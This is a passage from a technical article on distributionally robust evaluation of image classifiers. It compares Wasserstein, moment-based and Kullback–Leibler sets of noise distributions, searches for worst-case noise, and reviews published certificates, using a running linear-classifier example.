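which is 4% at $\varepsilon = 0.1$. A classifier with its boundary at distance 1 would have a worst failure probability of 1%. The worst case over the support of Gaussian noise was the same for both.

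This set is an example of a Wasserstein ball. A coupling of two distributions pairs draws from one with draws from the other, and the Wasserstein distance of order $p$ uses the pairing that moves the draws least:

$$W_p(P,Q) = \Big(\min_{\text{couplings}} \mathbb{E}\,\|\delta - \delta'\|^p\Big)^{1/p}, \qquad \delta' \sim P,\ \delta \sim Q.$$

If the reference $P$ is no noise at all, every draw starts at zero, and $W_2$ is just the root-mean-square size of $\delta$.

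### The dual problem and the growth condition

Searching over all distributions looks hopeless, but the problem reduces to choosing one number. Suppose the adversary pays a price $\lambda$ per unit of squared length. Then

$$\sup_{\mathbb{E}\|\delta\|^2 \le \varepsilon^2} \mathbb{E}[\ell] \;=\; \inf_{\lambda \ge 0} \Big\{ \lambda\varepsilon^2 + \sup_{\delta}\big[\, \ell\big(h(x+\delta),y\big) - \lambda\|\delta\|^2 \,\big] \Big\}.$$

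The left side can't exceed the right. For any permitted distribution and any $\lambda \ge 0$, the average loss equals the average of $\ell - \lambda\|\delta\|^2$ plus $\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\|\delta\|^2$. The first term is at most the inner supremum, and the second is at most $\lambda\varepsilon^2$.

Equality is harder to prove. Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*, proved it for very general spaces and costs. Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, independently published a similar result within days. Both versions cover the 0-1 loss, provided boundary points count as errors. *Distributionally Robust Optimization over Wasserstein Balls with i.i.d. Structure* (2025) restates the theorem and adds that some value of the dual variable attains the infimum. If the reference is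 itself random, one replaces $\|\delta\|$ with the distance from the reference draw and averages the inner supremum over those draws.

For the linear classifier, the adversary can either leave the input alone, which gives an inner value of 0, or push it to the boundary, which gives $1 - 0.25\lambda$. At $\lambda = 4$ both options are equally good, and the dual value is $4\varepsilon^2 = 0.04$, as before. The worst distribution puts 96% of the probability at zero and 4% on the shortest fooling perturbation. More generally, Gao and Kleywegt show that with $N$ data points as the reference, a worst distribution (if one exists) needs at most $N+1$ points, because the adversary moves each data point to a single place, except for one that it may split between two places.

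The inner supremum also shows when the worst-case average loss is finite. It is always finite if the loss is bounded. An unbounded loss must grow no faster than the squared distance, or else the adversary gains by going farther, however heavily squared distance is penalized. For example, if the loss is the cubed error of a linear predictor, the adversary can put probability $\varepsilon^2/t^2$ on perturbations of length $t$. This keeps the mean squared length at the allowed $\varepsilon^2$, but the average loss grows in proportion to $t$, so the worst case is infinite for every positive $\varepsilon$. For a Wasserstein distance of order $p$, the loss may grow like the $p$-th power of the distance but no faster.

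The squared error sits right at the limit. For the linear predictor $w^\top x + b$, the inner supremum is finite once $\lambda$ exceeds $\|w\|^2$, and minimising over $\lambda$ gives a worst mean squared error of

$$\big(|w^\top x + b - y| + \varepsilon\|w\|\big)^2.$$

If both predictors fit the clean input exactly and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the worst-case error when the adversary chooses the noise distribution is $10^{-8}$ for the nearly flat predictor with $\|w\| = 0.001$ and 10,000 for the steep one with $\|w\| = 1{,}000$. Over Gaussian noise, both predictors had infinite worst-case error.

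### Why the Gaussian's own budget is too large

An engineer whose camera has Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ would naturally set $\varepsilon$ to the root-mean-square size of that noise, 5.54. The worst failure probability is then 100%, because the adversary can direct all of that length toward the boundary, while real noise has almost none of its length in that direction. An $\varepsilon$ of only 0.5 is enough to make failure certain. A mean-square limit loose enough to admit the real noise is therefore as uninformative here as the ball that holds 99.9% of that noise.

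It seems better to use the Gaussian as the reference and limit only departures from it. The adversary then sees each Gaussian draw and may move it, as long as the root-mean-square movement stays within $\varepsilon$. The most efficient strategy is to move the draws that already lie nearest the boundary. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, about 0.2% of the length of a typical draw, the failure probability rises from $2.9 \times 10^{-7}$ to 0.27%, a factor of roughly 9,000. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it rises to 9.5%. This is more than the 4% found without noise, because the noise has already moved some draws part of the way to the boundary.

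The worst failure probability also depends on the order $p$. With no noise as the reference, it is $\min(1, (\varepsilon/0.5)^p)$. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is 20% for $p = 1$, 4% for $p = 2$ and one in 10 million for $p = 10$. In the limit $p = \infty$, the budget caps how far each draw can move, so the probability is 0 for $\varepsilon < 0.5$ and 1 otherwise. Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023) note in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* that this case corresponds to the usual pointwise attacker restricted to a norm ball. With the Gaussian reference, a cap of 0.1 describes an attacker who adds a small change to real noise. The linear classifier then fails on $\Phi(-4)$, or about 0.003%, of draws.

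### Moments and Kullback–Leibler balls

Suppose instead that the engineer trusts the measured mean and covariance of the noise and nothing else. With mean zero and a standard deviation of $\sigma$ in every direction, the one-sided Chebyshev inequality gives the worst failure probability:

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + m^2} = \frac{0.01}{0.01 + 0.25} \approx 3.8\%.$$

The adversary reaches this bound with noise that pushes the input 0.5 toward the boundary on one draw in 26 and 0.02 away from it on the others. This noise has the same total mean square as the Gaussian, but the adversary can't concentrate that mean square in one direction because the covariance is fixed.

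When only two moments are known, the adversary can choose a distribution with a very heavy tail. To guarantee a failure rate of one in a million, the classifier would need a margin of 100, compared with 0.48 under Gaussian noise. That margin exceeds the longest diagonal of the cube that holds all valid images, which is 55.4. Gao and Kleywegt find it curious that sets of distributions defined by moments treat certain moments as known exactly and everything else as unknown. Someone who has measured the covariance usually has data on the rest of the distribution too.

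A condition on the tails makes small failure rates possible again. If the noise has tails no heavier than the Gaussian's in any direction, in the sense used by Bertsimas and colleagues, their bound still applies and the worst failure probability is at most $3.7 \times 10^{-6}$.

A third option is to measure closeness with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\mathbb{E}_{\delta \sim Q}[\ln(q(\delta)/p(\delta))]$, where $q$ and $p$ are the densities of the adversary's noise and the reference. The divergence increases when the adversary makes rare perturbations common, wherever they lie. For a KL ball of radius $\eta$, the worst expected loss is the entropic value at risk with $\rho = e^{-\eta}$, so it is finite only if the loss has a finite exponential average for some $t > 0$. The squared error has no finite exponential average for any $t > 0$ under Student's t noise, so its worst case over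 a KL ball is infinite, even though its worst case over a Wasserstein ball of order 2 around the same noise is finite.

Here is what each set implies for the running example:

| Noise the adversary may choose | Worst failure probability |
|---|---|
| Only the Gaussian with $\sigma = 0.1$ | 0.000029% |
| Tails no heavier than the Gaussian's | at most 0.00037% |
| Gaussian, each draw moved by at most 0.1 | 0.003% |
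| KL divergence from the Gaussian at most 0.1 | 1% |
| Mean and covariance of the Gaussian | 3.8% |
| Any noise with root-mean-square size at most 0.1 | 4% |
| Gaussian, moved by 0.1 in root mean square | 9.5% |
| Any noise with root-mean-square size at most 5.54 | 100% |

A KL ball excludes any distribution that gives positive probability to a set with zero probability under the reference. If a camera rounds its Gaussian noise to 256 levels, the rounded noise has infinite KL divergence from the original, even though rounding moves the input by at most 0.11. If the reference is a distribution over a finite set of photographs, every distribution in the ball gives zero probability to photographs outside that set.

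Gao and Kleywegt give an example using the brightness histograms of a washed-out photograph, the true scene, and a picture too dark to make out. The KL divergence from the washed-out photograph is 5.05 for the true scene but only 2.33 for the dark picture, so any KL ball around the washed-out photograph that includes the true scene also includes the dark picture. The Wasserstein distance sensibly places the true scene closer, at 30.7 compared with 84.0 for the dark picture, because it accounts for how far apart brightness levels are.

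In high dimension, however, neither kind of ball handles an ordinary measurement error well. Suppose the engineer measured a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel and the true value is 0.125. The KL divergence between the two Gaussians is about 178, because a small discrepancy in each pixel adds up over 3,072 of them, but a KL ball of radius 15 already lets the adversary make the linear classifier fail on every draw. The Wasserstein distance of order 2 is 1.39, and a radius of 0.51 is enough for certain failure. Either ball, once it is large enough to include the true noise, therefore gives a worst case of 100%, although the true failure probability is 0.003%. With the covariance set, raising the standard deviation to 0.125 increases the worst case only from 3.8% to 5.9%.

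### Searching for the worst noise within a norm ball

Wang and colleagues' metric is the lowest success rate over a set of noise distributions within a perturbation budget. They prove that it is at most the success rate under any fixed distribution in the set and at least the success rate against a pointwise attacker. If the set contains every distribution within the budget, the metric equals the success rate against the pointwise attacker.

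The adversary can put all the probability on the most damaging perturbation, so the minimum is no higher than the success rate under attack. Conversely, if noise can cause an error, the budget contains a perturbation that causes it, and an attacker can use that perturbation. If the noise must be independent of the image, the same argument leads to a universal attack, a single perturbation that fools the model on as many images as possible.

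The metric therefore differs from an ordinary attack only because of the restrictions on the set. Wang and colleagues search a family of Gaussian mixtures:

1. For each image, small networks output the weights, means and covariances of several Gaussians in a space of 128 or 256 dimensions.
2. The method draws a perturbation from this mixture, enlarges it to the size of the image by interpolation, and squashes it into the budget.
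3. Training adjusts the small networks so that the perturbations reduce the right label's lead over the strongest wrong label.
4. With the mixture fixed, the method counts how often the classifier is still right on test images.

The results below are for ordinarily trained ResNet-18 networks and changes of up to 16/255 per pixel. Each figure is a share of the images that the network classified correctly without noise. Tiny ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet, and AutoAttack is a standard collection of strong attacks.

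| Data set | Learned noise | Gaussian | Uniform | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 76.29% | 95.28% | 97.21% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-100 | 58.65% | 86.51% | 91.48% | 0.02% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 53.20% | 92.26% | 95.17% | 0.00% |

Across all 12 combinations of network and data set, the success rate under learned noise ranged from 52% to 87%, always below the rate under Gaussian noise. Fixed noise causes hardly any errors on adversarially trained networks, so it is of little use for comparing them. For one such network on CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues report a success rate of 99.78% under Gaussian noise and 95.59% under learned noise, so learned noise caused 20 times as many failures.

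These experiments show convincingly that Gaussian and uniform noise can be far from the most harmful random noise within a budget, but they don't establish how harmful the worst noise is. Every figure comes from an imperfect search, so the true minimum success rate over the family can only be lower, and several results suggest that it is much lower. The paper proves that the worst image-dependent noise is at least as harmful as the worst image-independent noise, since the adversary can always ignore the image. But with seven Gaussians on CIFAR-10, the search found a success rate of 84.17% for image-dependent noise and 73.25% for independent noise. Noise that depended only on the label lowered the rate further, to 64.88%, although the headline figures come from a more flexible version that reached 76.27%.

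The success rate also depends on training time. On a small subset of CIFAR-10, the rate under a mixture of three Gaussians fell from 39% after 100 rounds of training to 25% after 500. The main experiments used 50 rounds. The comparison between networks also depends on which helper network supplies image features to the search. ResNet-50 appears about 10.5 points more robust than ResNet-18 when the search against it uses its own features, but the gap is less than 4 points when ResNet-18's features are used for both.

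The paper bounds the gap between the mixture family and the full set by the largest total variation distance from any permitted distribution to the nearest mixture. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If the full set includes distributions concentrated on a single point, that distance is 1 for any mixture of ordinary Gaussians, so the bound is uninformative. A longer search with a richer family would presumably bring the results closer to the AutoAttack column. To make the result a property of the classifier instead of the search, an evaluator would have to state the restriction on the noise explicitly, such as a minimum width or a covariance limit.

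The estimator requires a moderate amount of computation. Once trained, it took 4 seconds for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, compared with 30 seconds for AutoAttack. Training takes 69 seconds per round, or nearly an hour for 50 rounds, and an evaluator who tests a single model has to include that time.

### Certificates for shifted data

A search can miss the worst distribution, so other researchers have tried to prove bounds. They mostly use the data distribution as the reference. The budget then applies to the average over all inputs, so the adversary can leave some images unchanged and perturb others more.

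Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, fix the penalty weight $\lambda$. For each training image, their method takes 15 gradient steps to increase the loss minus $\lambda$ times the squared distance from the original image, then updates the network on the resulting image. If the loss is smooth and $\lambda$ is large enough, the penalty outweighs any upward curvature in the loss, so this objective has a single peak that gradient steps reliably find. ReLU units are not smooth, so the networks used a smooth substitute. Training took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training.

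With probability at least $1 - e^{-s}$, the resulting network's expected loss under any shift with mean squared distance up to $\varepsilon^2$ is at most

$$\lambda\varepsilon^2 + \text{average inner value on the training data} + \text{error term}.$$

The error term covers the difference between the training sample and the full data distribution, and it grows with the size of the model class and with $s$. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that it may make the bound too large for security-critical uses, and they left it out when they plotted the certificate. On MNIST, the inner problem was guaranteed to have a single peak for only 98% of the training images. For the others, gradient steps may stop short of the maximum and make the bound too low. All the methods they compared kept at least 99% accuracy on clean test images. Their method did best against small perturbations but worse than its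 competitors against large ones.

A bound on a smooth loss can also give only a loose bound on the error rate. In the running example, with the score treated as log-odds, the curvature of the cross-entropy is at most 1/4, so any penalty coefficient above 1/8 gives the penalized loss a single peak. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the adversary does best by pushing every draw 0.1 toward the boundary, which raises the loss from 0.474 to 0.513 and changes no label. Since a wrong answer has a loss of at least $\ln 2$, this bound proves only that the failure probability is below 74%, whereas the true worst case is 4% and comes from a quite different distribution.

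Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, bound accuracy directly, and for any base model. They add Gaussian noise to each input and classify a single noisy copy. Moving an image by a distance $r$ changes its chance of a correct answer by at most

$$\psi(r) = 2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{r}{2\sigma}\right) - 1,$$

because that is the total variation distance between the two Gaussians. The function $\psi$ flattens as $r$ grows, so the average of $\psi(r)$ over all images is at most $\psi$ of the average movement. However the adversary divides the budget among the images, accuracy falls by no more than that amount. With $\sigma = 0.5$, an average movement of 0.1 costs at most 8 percentage points, and an average movement of 0.5 at most 38.

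They also certified ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 against changes in colour. Rotating an image's hues by a random angle around the whole colour circle gives the classifier the same distribution of inputs for the original and any hue-shifted version. The certified accuracy was 87.9% for hue shifts of any size. For changes in the relative strength of red, green and blue, they showed the classifier one colour channel at random and certified 87.1% accuracy, also for changes of any size. These useful worst-case guarantees are possible because the defence discards the information that the perturbation alters. No similar defence works for Gaussian pixel noise, because it can alter all the information in an image.

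The calculation took about 25 seconds for 100,000 samples at 99.9% confidence. It certifies only the overall accuracy, so an adversary may still be able to change the label of any particular image.

Bai and colleagues measured how much an adversary gains from dividing the perturbation budget freely among images. They attacked networks from RobustBench, a public collection of robust models for CIFAR-10, with the same limit for every image and with a root-mean-square limit of the same size over the test set. Switching to the root-mean-square limit lowered average accuracy from 57.66% to 45.46% for a per-pixel limit of 8/255, and from 75.78% to 61.69% for a Euclidean limit of 0.5.

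The measured accuracy depended heavily on the choice of attack. With a common attack loss, accuracy appeared to be 79.00% under the freer per-pixel budget, higher than under the stricter limit. An optimal attack can't do worse with a freer budget, but this one kept optimizing against images the network already got wrong. The lower figures came from a modified loss that ignores those images.

They also derived an approximation to the worst average loss. For small $\varepsilon$ and order 2, it is the clean average plus $\varepsilon$ times the root mean square of the loss gradient's length. They used this to calculate bounds on accuracy in 0.2 to 1.5 seconds per 100 images, compared with 175 to 2,369 seconds for AutoAttack. But the bounds are asymptotic, and at 8/255 the lower bound on the accuracy that survives an attack was above the measured value for some networks, so it can't serve as a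 certificate at that size. *Wasserstein distributional adversarial training for deep neural networks* (2025) moves from evaluation to training, which Bai and colleagues had left for later.

### Is the radius any less arbitrary?

A sceptic may reply that this replaces an arbitrary norm-ball radius with an arbitrary Wasserstein radius, which someone still has to justify, and adds an arbitrary choice of order.

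One advantage of a mean-square budget is that misjudging it changes the result less than misjudging the radius of a norm ball. With a norm ball, the linear classifier's worst failure probability jumps from 0 at a radius of 0.49 to 1 at 0.51. With a mean-square budget, raising $\varepsilon$ from 0.10 to 0.11 raises that probability from 4% to 4.8%.

An evaluator can also report the dual price. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) shows that the worst-case value is a concave function of the transport budget, and that the dual price bounds how fast it rises. In the running example the dual price is 4, so each extra 0.01 of mean squared distance adds four percentage points of failure until the total reaches 100%, and a reader can use this to convert the result to another budget. For a neural network the dual price changes with the budget, so a curve is more informative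 than one point, as it is for norm balls.

It would be more satisfying to set the radius from data, by choosing a ball around the sample's distribution just large enough to contain the true one with high confidence. That ball shrinks as the sample grows, but the general rate that Bai and colleagues cite is $N^{-1/d}$ for $N$ samples in $d$ dimensions. In 3,072 dimensions, halving the radius would take about $10^{925}$ times as many samples. They mention a result that avoids this dependence on dimension for Lipschitz losses and light-tailed data, but it bounds the loss on new data without shrinking the ball.

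Blanchet and Murthy suggest a more practical way to choose the radius. Any coupling gives an upper bound on the distance, so an engineer who knows how the noise model is wrong can calculate a radius that covers the flaw. In the earlier example of flickering light with a standard deviation of 0.001, pairing each noise draw with the same draw plus flicker gives a root-mean-square movement of 0.055, which justifies using that radius. But the worst failure probability over the resulting ball is 3.8%, while the true value with the flicker is $6.1 \times 10^{-6}$. Even if the radius is the exact Wasserstein distance, 0.014, the worst failure probability is 0.46%. Both radii are well founded, but both balls also contain noise far more harmful than the flicker. An engineer who knows that much about the flaw would do better to add the flicker to the noise model and calculate the failure probability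 directly.
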